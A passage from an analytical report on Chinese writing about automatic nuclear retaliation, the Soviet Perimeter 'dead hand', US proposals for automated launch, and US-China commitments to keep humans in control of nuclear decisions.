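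Although the affirmation came out of talks about AI, it names no technology, so a trigger made of seismometers and simple rules would breach it as surely as one that used a neural network. The UN resolution's general demand for human control also covers every kind of command system, but its request for doctrines forbidding autonomous decisions applies only to systems that integrate AI. RSIS takes AI in this setting to mean software trained on large amounts of data, as opposed to software that follows pre-programmed rules. On that definition, the Soviet Perimeter would fall outside the request.

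### Why nobody can verify the pledge

The affirmation is a political statement that includes no definitions, equipment declarations or inspections. Saalman finds that China has not made clear what it means by human control. China's official writings on nuclear command set out principles but few operational details, and most of what outsiders know comes from secondary sources. The November 2025 white paper is more specific than its predecessors, but it only lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China is building.

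Even a more open government would find it hard to prove that it was keeping this promise. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but an automatic trigger might differ from a crewed system only in its software and one connection. Leaders could also leave the trigger switched off until a crisis, and inspectors would then find nothing wrong in peacetime.

A full inspection would also show a rival how launch orders travel and therefore what to attack. This is a particular problem for China, which worries about whether its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Sun writes that mutual transparency is unlikely in the near term because nuclear weapons are so sensitive, and that verification difficulties and a lack of trust make even dialogue harder.

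A government that wanted a dead hand to deter its enemies would have to reveal the system, and so reveal that it had broken its promise of human control. This is only slightly reassuring, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which suggests that a government may want assured retaliation even when the enemy does not know about it.

Specialists disagree about how far states have already integrated AI into nuclear command. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear power intends to build it directly into its command systems, while RSIS says both China and the United States have been exploring this. They may mean different things by "integration."

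### Proposals from unofficial talks

Tsinghua's center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and published three reports on terminology. Diplomats call these Track 2 talks because scholars and retired officials take part instead of serving officials. The governments were also talking again, and when Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI.

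Sun proposes extending the Lima affirmation by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, promoting it at the UN, and perhaps applying it to other strategic weapons. He also proposes making it more precise by having experts break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into the steps of deployment and decision, identify the risk at each step, and look for red lines that both governments could accept. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

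The second idea is more useful for addressing automatic retaliation, because going through a launch step by step would force the two sides to say whether a person must act after the attack begins and whether a bunker crew is enough. Sun does not raise those questions, and he advises against rushing into substantive military talks.

Qi proposes a channel for communicating during accidents that involve AI. Its only purpose would be to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, without assigning blame. A standard message would give the time window, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about the cause, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain the problem. The channel could help leaders who had received a doubtful warning, but it would not stop a machine that launched without waiting for an answer, and a dead hand is built to work when communications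 have failed. The proposal therefore assumes that a person still decides whether to launch.

Qi also mentions limited sharing of testing and validation practices, and argues that mutual no-first-use pledges would help keep the balance stable.

On the American side, Shanahan wants official as well as unofficial talks, and he wants the leaders of every nuclear power to state clearly and publicly that people will oversee all aspects of nuclear use. He also wants U.S. officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study how AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons could influence a nuclear decision. Washington could take these last two steps without China's agreement, but neither would let Beijing check the result.

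## Chinese commentary on American and Russian automatic retaliation, 2024 to 2026

Automatic retaliation returned to public discussion in 2024, when Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin revised their proposal for an American dead hand. In July 2025 a Russian politician invoked Perimeter in a quarrel with the American president, and in August 2026 two American scholars reported that automated nuclear threats may work better than ordinary ones. No direct Chinese reply to any of these has been found, though nobody has searched Chinese newspapers and journals thoroughly enough to rule one out. Chinese writers who mentioned the subject in these years mostly did so while assessing American or Russian military AI or the dangers of AI in nuclear command.

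### The American proposal of 2024

War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) keeps the central idea of Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article, that the president chooses responses to various attacks in advance and a machine can carry them out. Its main change is to give the system two modes. In manual mode, AI would process warning data faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack, but he would still give the order. In automatic mode, the system would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest of his chosen responses, and authorise that response itself.

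Soon after his election, the president would go through possible enemy first strikes with his advisers and make his choices in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin think this would improve on the present arrangement, in which a president would have less than ten minutes to decide and no practice, because presidents do not take part in the military's nuclear exercises. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so. Podvig's documents describe almost the same Soviet plan from the 1980s, which failed to win the leaders' support.

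Lowther and McGiffin also say more about safety than they did in 2019. They propose that several algorithms of different designs assess each piece of data, and that the system pass it on only if all of them agree. Otherwise a person would have to step in. They compare this with the American practice of checking a satellite's report of a launch against radar. The comparison overstates the safeguard, because a satellite and a radar detect different things, whereas a fault in one satellite would affect every algorithm reading its data. They also do not explain who would step in if the algorithms disagreed in automatic mode and the president was dead.

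They insist that their design "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority". That is true only if the president's choice in peacetime counts as the decision, because in automatic mode nobody would judge whether a reported attack was real. Xi and Biden affirmed human control the same year, but their statement also doesn't settle whether a peacetime choice counts.

China is more prominent in the 2024 version. Nearly all the threatening weapons that Lowther and McGiffin named in 2019 were Russian, but in 2024 their list of changes since then began with China's "unprecedented expansion of its nuclear arsenal", followed by Russia's war in Ukraine and North Korea's build-up. Chinese readers would therefore have had more reason than before to see the proposal as aimed at China. They would also have had less reason to mistake it for official policy, because by 2024 both men worked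 for the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, whereas in 2019 McGiffin had been an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

Their account makes Perimeter sound cruder than the evidence suggests. They write that the system would treat a loss of contact with the leadership as proof of an American decapitation strike and launch its command rockets. They don't mention the sensors that detect nuclear explosions or the bunker crew, so a reader who knew Perimeter only from this article would think that a broken cable could trigger a launch. They do credit the system with letting Soviet leaders ride out a first strike, which is the best argument for such a system.

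### A Chinese case against American military AI

The Chinese article that comes closest to answering Lowther and McGiffin is Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (The impact of American military AI on strategic stability between China and the United States), published in a Shanghai journal of international affairs. Ding works at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law. Jiang, now at Fudan University, was one of the Chinese contributors to the 2019 SIPRI volume. Their references run to November 2024, so they could have cited Lowther and McGiffin's new proposal, which would have been their best evidence that some Americans want to automate nuclear launch. They cite neither that article nor the one from 2019, and they do not mention Lowther and McGiffin or Perimeter.

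They argue that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional weapons into its nuclear forces to preserve its military superiority and "hegemony". They acknowledge that some members of Congress and officials want to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and that official American policy requires a person to confirm any decision to launch.

Their evidence is mostly about activities around the launch decision. They cite a report that the American military uses AI to predict missile launches, and experiments in using AI to forecast the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. They also cite General Hyten's view that AI would have an important role in the next nuclear command system. In 2019, Li Xiang had cited Hyten in support of keeping humans in charge. The two remarks are compatible, since AI can be important in a system where people decide, but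 they leave very different impressions of American intentions. Another example is the upgrade of a network that carries emergency orders to Air Force units, but the upgrade they describe is better data storage, which has little to do with AI.

The B-21 bomber is the closest they come to describing an American machine that launches on its own. They write that the United States plans versions with and without a pilot. Because the aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, they do not rule out an uncrewed nuclear strike. But an uncrewed bomber would not necessarily make the decision itself, because a commander elsewhere could still order the strike and release the weapon.

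#### How a human decision becomes a formality

Ding and Jiang's more original argument is that people could lose control of nuclear use even if the law required their approval. A commander in a nuclear crisis would have very little time and too much information, and would know that a mistake could be catastrophic. Because AI can sort the information quickly and does not panic, the commander would be inclined to hand it part of the decision. They mention a Carnegie Mellon University team that cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but do not claim that the decisions were nuclear.

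Ding and Jiang also draw on psychological research to argue that people tend to trust machines too much. They write that people resent betrayal by other people more than by machines, accept a system's output without checking it, and assume that an old system's safety checks still exist in its replacement. Their most concrete example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. Its operators reported doing little except approving its choices, which they treated as if a person had made them.

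They conclude that giving up some command authority to AI may become normal among rival powers, although everyone demands that the final launch decision stay with humans. Horowitz made this argument from automation bias against the first American proposal. It applies equally to the manual mode of the second, because a president who sees his own peacetime choice on the screen, with a few minutes left, may find it hard to reject.

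Ding and Jiang then list what could go wrong once people depend on the system. Data about nuclear war is scarce, so the AI may misread a tense situation. It may fail to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one when the same facilities serve both. Its American designers might build in the assumption that China is hostile, which would make it more likely to recommend attack. An enemy could also feed it forged radar signals. Ding and Jiang write that such deception could even make the AI launch an unnecessary nuclear attack. This shifts the argument from an AI that advises to one that can launch weapons, and they have not shown that anyone plans to build the latter. Their reasoning would support a weaker claim, that a deceived AI adviser could persuade a frightened president to launch.

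#### First strikes and the arms race

They base their argument about first strikes on the balance between attack and defence. In their view, AI would improve American nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them, make Chinese missile bases and submarines easier to find, and strengthen the defences that China's surviving missiles would face. An American government that expected little retaliation would have a stronger motive to strike first.

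Each step of the argument is plausible, but some of the evidence is weak. As evidence that AI improves American defences, they cite Pathfinder, a system that analyses data from radars in the far north of the continent. By their own account, Pathfinder has been shown to track small drones, which is little evidence that it could help stop intercontinental missiles. They also do not address the physical limits that led Jia and Wang to conclude in 2020 that enough Chinese missiles would survive.

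If Ding and Jiang are right about the danger, China is the kind of vulnerable nuclear power that Horowitz thinks gains most from automating retaliation. But Ding and Jiang write that China is responding by making its missiles more mobile, better hidden and better at getting through defences. One of their examples is the DF-41, an intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads.

Ding and Jiang also describe China developing new forces, including drones, electronic warfare and anti-submarine weapons, to weaken an opponent's nuclear surveillance, command and communications. These capabilities would give the Americans a reason to want a dead hand, because Lowther and McGiffin justify their proposal by the fear that an order might come too late or never reach the forces. Ding and Jiang present the arms race as something the United States starts and China is forced to join, and they do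 not ask how an American planner would react to a Chinese ability to cut the president off from his missiles.

They argue that the arms race would be hard to stop because private companies now lead in AI and profit from spreading it. Inspectors could not easily find software hidden in ordinary computer centres, and even a system's owners may be unable to explain its behaviour. Automated missile defences could make matters worse by feeding into a decision to launch on warning, leaving a rival unable to tell whether they were for defence or attack.

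#### What they want China to propose

Ding and Jiang recommend that China call for limits on fully autonomous systems in the nuclear field, with a human operator verifying and approving every key decision. This would forbid any automatic retaliation, but it might permit a Perimeter with a crew if the officer in the bunker could verify the sensor data. Their proposed joint commitment with the United States is stricter. It would require several layers of human supervision over every launch decision, which a single isolated crew could hardly provide.

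They also suggest that China press the nuclear-armed states to give up launch on warning, because a fault or false alarm could cause an accidental launch. The suggestion is awkward for China, since the US Defense Department believes that China is building the sensors for such a posture. The article's definition of launch on warning also fits China's policy of early warning counterstrike, which it does not mention. Elsewhere they recommend that China improve its own warning and command systems to give leaders more time and reduce mistakes, which is consistent with their first suggestion only if China uses the extra time to wait.

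### Perimeter in Chinese writing about Russia

On 31 July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, brought up Perimeter in a public dispute with Donald Trump. Trump had shortened his deadline for Russia to begin ceasefire talks over Ukraine, and Medvedev answered on social media with a warning about Russia's nuclear capabilities (Shelton, 2025, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*). NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, described the warning as a reference to the Soviet-era system for automatic retaliation. Ukrainian News' *Trump says US prepared for nuclear conflict with russia* reports that Medvedev reminded Trump of the Dead Hand.

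The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". According to Meduza's *Trump orders two nuclear submarines to ‘appropriate regions’* (2025), he called the order a precaution in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He later told the broadcaster Newsmax that the United States was "totally prepared".

The order was less alarming than it sounded. In CSIS's *Trump Moves “Nuclear” Subs*, Mark Cancian and Chris Park reason that the submarines were almost certainly attack submarines, which have nuclear engines but have carried no nuclear weapons since the 1990s. They were reported in position only two days after the order, so they must already have been in Europe or the western Pacific. American ballistic missile submarines can hit Russia from anywhere in the Atlantic and would gain nothing by moving closer. The Kremlin's spokesman,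 Dmitry Peskov, also played the order down, saying that American submarines are always on alert anyway and asking everyone to be very careful with nuclear rhetoric.

Medvedev's remark shows how Perimeter's political use has changed since Soviet leaders kept the system secret. The United States responded with a public show of force, but Cancian and Park did not think the exchange altered the nuclear balance.

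Shelton reports that Trump was threatening China and India with tariffs over their energy ties with Russia, which gave China an interest in the quarrel. Chinese media probably covered it, but no Chinese article about it has turned up, so it is unknown whom they blamed or whether they explained what the Dead Hand was.

#### A news report in September 2026

The only Chinese news item found concerns a later event. On 30 September 2026 the portal China.com relayed a report from three days earlier in the British newspaper the Sunday Times. According to the portal's summary, Russia is running a system called the "Dead Hand" and has reopened "Facility 1335", a huge site under the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, for use in a nuclear counterattack. The site is described as able to withstand a nuclear attack.

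According to the headline, Russia has restarted the Dead Hand retaliation system, but according to the summary, the system is running and Russia has reopened the facility. The difference matters because the commander of Russia's missile forces had already said in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. A reopened command bunker would suggest that Russia was reinforcing the system, and would fit a crewed system at least as well as an unmanned one. The summary contains no opinion on Russia's conduct, and its tone is closer to curiosity about a secret weapon than to admiration or alarm.

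#### Wu Qiong's single passage

Wu Qiong (2025), a lecturer at Ningxia University, published a longer study, *俄罗斯人工智能军事化的新进展、动因及安全影响* (New developments, motives and security effects of Russia's military AI), in a Chinese journal that covers Russia and its neighbours. The article discusses robots, drones, cyberattacks and command systems in detail, but Perimeter only in one short passage. Wu Qiong writes that the Soviet Union developed this "automated command and control system" in 1974. If the leadership and the military command were destroyed, computers would use their stored data to complete the nuclear counterattack on their own. A major test in November 1984 hit a target on the Kamchatka peninsula, and the system entered service the following year.

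The passage describes strictly automatic retaliation, with no advance permission from the leaders and no crew. The omission of the crew is surprising because Wu Qiong's only cited source for the passage is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which other writers have used for their accounts of the duty officers in the buried sphere. Chang Lijun's 2021 newspaper feature had also left out these officers. A Chinese scholar who relied on Wu's academic article would misunderstand how the Soviet system worked.

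Wu Qiong mentions Perimeter in the article's section on why Russia values military AI, as an example of a long tradition of investing in military technology. The mention comes after Stalin's demand for a modern army and the Soviet drones of the Cold War, and before the reforms that followed Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Wu Qiong presents the system as a technical achievement and does not say whether it still operates.

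In the section on security effects, Wu Qiong warns that military robots may become the real decision-makers in war, and that hardware faults and algorithms nobody can explain could start an accidental conflict between Russia and NATO. The section does not mention Perimeter, although the warning would apply far more strongly to a computer that controls nuclear retaliation. A few pages later, Wu Qiong partly credits the caution and rational judgement of the superpowers' leaders for the absence of nuclear war between them, although by Wu Qiong's own description the Soviet Union had meanwhile built a machine to act when its leaders were gone.

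In discussing arms racing, Wu Qiong describes Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead and travel up to 10,000 kilometres, as Russia's answer to NATO's unmanned naval programmes. The article does not discuss who would decide to use the warhead once the drone was at sea.

#### Is Russia treated more gently?

Chinese writers on the subject seem to be less critical of Russia than of the United States. Ding and Jiang attribute American military AI to a wish for hegemony and describe Chinese weapons as a forced response. Wu Qiong attributes Russian military AI largely to outside pressure, including NATO exercises near Russia's borders and American advances, and usually describes a Western programme before the Russian response to it. In 2021, Chang also blamed the United States for Perimeter's return.

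Wu Qiong does, however, describe Russian deepfakes, networks of fake social media accounts and an attack on Ukraine's power grid, and holds both sides responsible for the growing danger of accidental war. The studies' different aims may also partly explain the difference in tone. Ding and Jiang's research came from a project about American nuclear forces, whereas Wu Qiong set out to explain Russian policy, and explaining a government's motives easily reads as sympathy. The uneven treatment is clearest on Perimeter itself. Ding and Jiang devote pages to the possibility that Americans will one day leave nuclear decisions to machines, while Wu Qiong believes that the Soviet Union had already done so and raises no objection.

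### Automated threats

American discussion then turned to a use of automation that Chinese authors had hardly considered, in which a state threatens that a machine will launch nuclear weapons if its opponent crosses some line. Perimeter was meant for retaliation. In August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reported a survey experiment on whether such a threat would work. Joshua Schwartz teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz is the political scientist who had criticised the American proposal of 2019.

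A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is usually hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the launch to a computer gives up the chance to back down, and the computer would launch even if doing so were irrational. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether this makes people take the threat more seriously.

They surveyed more than 100 members of the British parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, and others read that an automated system would attack as soon as Russian sensors detected an intervention. They assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups should come from the automation.

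Members of the public who read the automated version were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. Among the members of parliament, automation raised support for backing down by nine points but did not, on average, make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred the safer choice.

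The parliamentary result is weaker than the public one because so few people took part. The article gives no margins of error, but a rough calculation is possible. If 100 members were divided into two equal groups, each answered once, and opinion was evenly split, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. A gap of nine points could then easily be chance. For 1,000 members of the public the same calculation gives about 3 points, so a difference of 13 is very unlikely to be accidental. The true figures depend on the exact design, but the public's reaction is the better evidence.

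Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. They stress the danger of malfunction, hacking and excessive trust in computers, and think most leaders would refuse to give up control. A state could also bluff, since nobody can easily verify that a launch system is automatic. They propose deterring other states from building one by threatening sanctions, strengthening second-strike forces and negotiating a multilateral ban that each country also writes into its own law. They write that China and the United States have informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions, but this overstates the commitment in the 2024 wording.

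The experiment has limited relevance to China because it tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional intervention, and China's no-first-use pledge rules that out. A Chinese author who accepted the pledge could not use the result to argue for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test whether automation makes a threat of retaliation more convincing. The effect might be smaller in that case, because people already expect a country that has suffered a nuclear attack to strike back.

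They suspect that claims to have automated launch would be more believable from autocratic governments known to distrust their own armed forces, a description that fits China. If they are right, China might find it difficult to convince others that it had not built such a system. By early October 2026, Chinese scholars had had only eight weeks to respond, so the lack of a known reply means little.

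### The expert surveys of 2025 and 2026

Two surveys of Chinese expert writing cover broader topics, though neither deals directly with automatic retaliation. The first, the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025), covers early warning, cyberattacks and threats to China's nuclear forces. It includes an article by Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, who warned in April 2025 that AI in nuclear command makes escalation more likely.

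Some of the analysts it cites expect AI not only to sort warning data but also to offer commanders possible responses to a nuclear threat. That is close to the manual mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, though theirs would draw on choices the US president had already made. An analyst can therefore reject automatic launch and still be interested in AI that recommends responses, and Ding and Jiang's warning about decisions that become formalities applies to Chinese plans too.

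Analysts at China's National University of Defence Technology feared that AI-assisted cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear weapons systems so quickly that a country would feel pressed to use its weapons in a crisis, especially if it planned to launch on warning. This problem is much closer to the one Perimeter was built to solve. Other Chinese analysts recommended more backup networks, stronger defences for particular facilities and layouts that are hard for an enemy to map. These measures would help an order get through after an attack without changing who gives it.

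The survey also helps identify who wrote the PLA Daily article of 20 July 2021 that warned against automated nuclear retaliation. The Jamestown Foundation describes an opinion piece published in the newspaper that day about drone swarms that could break through air defences and destroy China's launchers, command networks and warning systems before China could retaliate. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, lists an article by Xu Lin and two co-authors from the same newspaper and day, and its title calls AI a key variable for global strategic stability.

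The date and subject suggest that all three references are to one article, although the newspaper may have printed several such articles that day. If it was one article, it discussed the strongest reason to build a dead hand, that an attack could destroy the command system, and still advised against building one. That would make its warning more considered than a reminder about the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

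Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, reportedly added in September 2024 that higher readiness among the nuclear powers means more false alarms. Web searches did not turn up his original words, so it is unclear whether he was referring to automation. His point, like the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, is a stronger argument against Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode than against Perimeter.

Jingdong Yuan's survey, published in May 2026, reports that Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI and regard human intervention as central. Their reasons, such as errors that nobody can explain and corrupted data, are mostly those given in the 2023 collection of Chinese views that Yuan co-wrote for the European Leadership Network. The survey and the collection share some material, so they are not independent.

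He also finds some consensus among Chinese experts that no nuclear-armed state clearly intends to apply AI or autonomous systems to its nuclear weapons. They expect AI to have more effect on warning, command and missile defence. Experts who believe this have little reason to argue about an American dead hand, which may help explain why Chinese replies to Lowther and McGiffin are hard to find. Their view is harder to reconcile with Wu Qiong's account of a Soviet computer that would retaliate by itself, unless they regard Perimeter as old-fashioned automation or as no longer in use.

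Yuan gives mixed evidence on how serious the danger is. He reports general confidence that strategic stability will hold, because nuclear powers protect their weapons by hardening, hiding and duplicating them. But he also writes, citing Ding and Jiang, that American AI will upset the nuclear balance between the two countries. Some of his generalisations are hard to check. His footnote for the claim that American military AI would undermine stability in a crisis and feed an arms race contains only the placeholder "Chinese sources here".

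Yuan calls China's position on AI in nuclear command ambivalent. Experts from the five recognised nuclear powers have discussed a general declaration that a human must stay in the decision process. Analysts he cites think China stayed out of the summit declarations on military AI to keep as much freedom as possible while it competes with the United States.

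## Whether any Chinese author has argued for automatic retaliation

No named Chinese author appears to have argued that a machine should launch China's nuclear weapons without a human decision. A few have discussed launchers and delivery systems that would work more independently, one of them with some approval. Others support using machines to protect the channels that carry launch orders. Neither position implies support for automatic retaliation, because a leader could still personally order the launch of missiles that steer themselves, over a network that repairs itself.

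### Launch by machine

Any Chinese advocate of automatic retaliation would probably appear in the English-language surveys of Chinese writing, because a call for a dead hand would have been a striking find. Su and Yuan drew on missile and command journals as well as policy magazines, and none of their extracts recommends automatic retaliation. In 2025 the Jamestown Foundation found analysts who want AI to sort warnings and suggest responses, but it cited none who would let AI launch the missiles.

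The closest passage to such an argument in a military magazine appeared in Military Digest (军事文摘) in 2022, and Su and Yuan translate it. Writing about Russian military AI, Wu Xiaoning and two co-authors reason that if computers always handled data quickly and accurately, leaders organising the use of nuclear weapons should rely on AI to remove errors from their picture of the situation. They then reject the premise, citing research concluding that AI cannot be fully trusted with nuclear weapons. Even the first half of the passage, which could be mistaken for an endorsement if read alone, is about assessing a situation, not launching.

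According to the Jamestown Foundation, an expert argued in the Global Times in 2022 that countries may be forced to consider using nuclear weapons pre-emptively because nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear warhead. This argument is about when to use nuclear weapons and leaves open who or what decides.

Neither survey cites posts from online military forums, so enthusiasts may have called for a Chinese dead hand there. Such a post would be weak evidence about policy, much weaker than a proposal in a PLA textbook or by a serving missile officer. The one known discussion of automated retaliation in the PLA's own newspaper, in 2021, warned against it.

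### More autonomous launchers

In 2020 Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin published an article on AI and nuclear weapons in the Aerodynamic Missile Journal (飞航导弹). Su and Yuan quote it three times without naming its authors in the text, and only the footnotes show that the quotations come from the same article.

The first extract lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence and assisting decisions, improving command and control, and developing launchers with more autonomy to strengthen the weapons' "autonomous strike capability". According to the second extract, such launchers are technically achievable, and the obstacles are reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's trust.

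The second extract seems to be part of an item-by-item assessment of the list, though on its own it can look like a proposal, especially in English. In Chinese, its first sentence repeats the last item of the list almost word for word, and a comment on feasibility follows. However, the extract calls the difficulties "obstacles", a word people often use for things they hope to overcome, and nothing in the quoted lines urges anyone to stop.

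The third extract makes it unlikely that the authors were advocating automatic retaliation. It contains the objection about reliability and trust described earlier, and adds that nobody has yet found a good way to make AI explain its instructions. The authors also list reliability and trust among the obstacles to autonomous launchers, so they were describing a possibility whose main difficulties they considered unsolved.

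They may also have taken the list from foreign work. They refer to "the military" (军方) without saying whose, whereas another author in Su and Yuan's collection, comparing China with the United States, refers to "our country's army". But they present the list as the result of preliminary analysis, and Su and Yuan do not trace it to a foreign source. The original article might settle the question, but web searches did not find it.

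It is also unclear what the launchers would do by themselves. A vehicle could drive, hide and prepare its missile without a crew and still wait for a human order to fire. "Autonomous strike capability" could also include deciding when to fire, but the quoted lines do not define the phrase.

A similar passage from 2020 is certainly borrowed. Wen Lihao and Long Kun, whom Su and Yuan describe as PLA analysts, write that AI could help nuclear delivery systems operate "more autonomously and accurately" and resist jamming and deception. Su and Yuan report that the two were following a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. In 2022 Long Kun, apparently the same person, and Xu Nengwu wrote the collection's strictest proposal, the ban described earlier on AI in nuclear command and on unmanned nuclear carriers. Long could evidently list possible uses of AI without supporting them.

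Zhang Dongdong, an academic at Dalian Maritime University, is more favourable. Saalman reports that in 2022 he listed better performance by "autonomous nuclear delivery platforms" as one way AI could reduce nuclear risk. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese author approving of autonomy in nuclear delivery. But Su and Yuan quote an article of his with the same title and year, in which he warns that machine learning could expose hidden nuclear forces and weaken confidence in a second strike. He was weighing benefits against dangers, and a delivery platform operates after somebody has ordered a launch.

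The Chinese hardware that Saalman lists supports the same conclusion, because the functions she identifies help a weapon reach its target. She identifies precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26 missile, and lists the CJ-10, a cruise missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, under autonomy and swarming.

### Getting the order through

Support for automation that helps orders get through is easier to find. Han Hongtao, writing in National Defence Technology in 2022, suggests using AI to defend nuclear command systems against cyberattack and jamming, and building networks that repair themselves. He also thinks autonomous systems could make communications more resilient. Luo Xi wrote in 2019 that such systems could help nuclear command recover after an attack, in the same article that warned of a greater risk of nuclear war.

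Han also says the network needs protection because AI could make conventional weapons better at destroying the main points of the nuclear command system. This is close to the danger that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. He proposes a sturdier network. Perimeter's command rockets do a similar job by carrying an order around destroyed headquarters, and a government could build such rockets without automating the decision to launch. None of the extracts in Su and Yuan mentions command rockets.

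A self-repairing network cannot help if everyone with the authority to use it is dead, and anyone arguing for automatic retaliation would have to start from that case.

### The case a Chinese advocate could make

No Chinese author is known to have argued for automatic retaliation, so the following case is a reconstruction. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and its leaders keep the launch decision to themselves. An enemy that killed them in a surprise attack might escape retaliation even if many Chinese missiles survived. An automatic system that the leaders switched on in a crisis, and that launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Chinese soil, would remove the enemy's hope of escaping retaliation by killing them.

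The best argument for such a trigger would be that it fits a no-first-use policy better than early warning counterstrike does, because it responds only after explosions. Leaders who trusted it could also keep their missiles on lower alert.

An advocate of automatic retaliation could also appeal to the Party's distrust of its officers, since a machine cannot disobey. Su and Yuan see the replacement of the Rocket Force's top leaders as evidence that political considerations matter more than technical ones in Chinese thinking about these risks.

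How much the trigger would add to deterrence depends on which part of China's second strike is weak. The chance of retaliation, *p*, is the chance *s* that enough missiles survive multiplied by the chance *c* that a launch order reaches them:

p = s × c

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker expects to lose ten times as much from retaliation as it would gain from attacking. It then has a reason to hold back if *p*, the chance of retaliation, is above 0.1. Suppose also that human leaders would have a 0.4 chance of getting an order through, and that a dead hand would raise this to 0.95.

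| Chance that enough missiles survive | Chance of retaliation, human order | Chance of retaliation, dead hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.475 | The attacker holds back in both cases |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.19 | The attacker holds back only because of the dead hand |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0475 | The attacker has no reason to hold back in either case |

The dead hand makes a difference only in the middle row. Chinese optimists such as Jia and Wang expect enough missiles to survive, which would put China in the top row. Pessimists fear that AI will find the missiles, which would put China in the bottom row, where it would need more missiles or better hiding places before an automatic trigger could help. This may be one reason no Chinese author is known to have argued for automation, even though some fear for China's second strike.

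A Chinese opponent of automatic retaliation would probably reply that China should protect its missiles and command posts. Saalman summarises a 2018 report for Tsinghua's security center in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng suggested ways to do this. They proposed attacking the enemy's detection equipment and using deception, including "adversarial networks" (AI programs that can generate misleading data). They also thought stronger silos could preserve a second strike.

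The opponent could add that killing China's leaders might not prevent an order to retaliate. Saalman cites an American study of China's nuclear command that describes underground, road-mobile and airborne command posts, and a likely direct line from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. These posts would help only if someone with authority survived to use them, and the advocate's best reply is that the study does not establish who would succeed the leaders.

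The opponent could also cite Lu Chuanying, a specialist on internet governance, who wrote in 2025 that the opacity of AI in nuclear control systems would lead people to doubt its decisions in an emergency. The advocate could answer that a system triggered by a few fixed conditions would not be opaque, but this would not satisfy leaders who object to giving up the decision at all.

### Early warning counterstrike as a substitute

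A dead hand and early warning counterstrike are both meant to stop an enemy from profiting by killing China's leaders. A dead hand retaliates without them after the attack lands. Early warning counterstrike keeps the decision with the Party's leaders, giving them the chance to order retaliation while they are still alive. It also launches the missiles before an attack can destroy them, which a dead hand cannot do.

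China is building radars and satellites for early warning, but no evidence has emerged that it is building an automatic trigger. It therefore seems to prefer early warning counterstrike to automatic retaliation. This is an inference, since the Jamestown Foundation quotes no Chinese author who calls early warning counterstrike a substitute for automation. *The Science of Military Strategy* (2020) instead justifies it on the grounds that reacting quickly is critical to reducing losses and seizing the initiative in a counterattack.

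Early warning counterstrike is an incomplete substitute for a dead hand because satellites have trouble seeing cruise missiles and stealth bombers, which give off much weaker infrared signals than ballistic missiles. The Foundation thinks the PLA wants to detect these weapons mainly to shoot them down, not to launch a nuclear counterstrike before they arrive. A stealthy attack on Beijing might therefore kill the leaders before they knew about it. Chinese analysts in Saalman's earlier study feared this kind of missed attack. Early warning counterstrike would fail in that case, but a dead hand could still work.

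Early warning counterstrike also creates a new reason to automate, because leaders with only minutes to decide might simply agree with a verdict merged from all the sensors. The Foundation names three signs that would suggest China has better safeguards:

- Merged sensor data has only an advisory role.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Leaders talk more openly about false alarms.

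It finds few of these signs in Chinese writing. This suggests that the Foundation's concern about a rushed human decision is better supported than any claim about a Chinese dead hand, but it does not show that China lacks the safeguards.

### What outsiders expect

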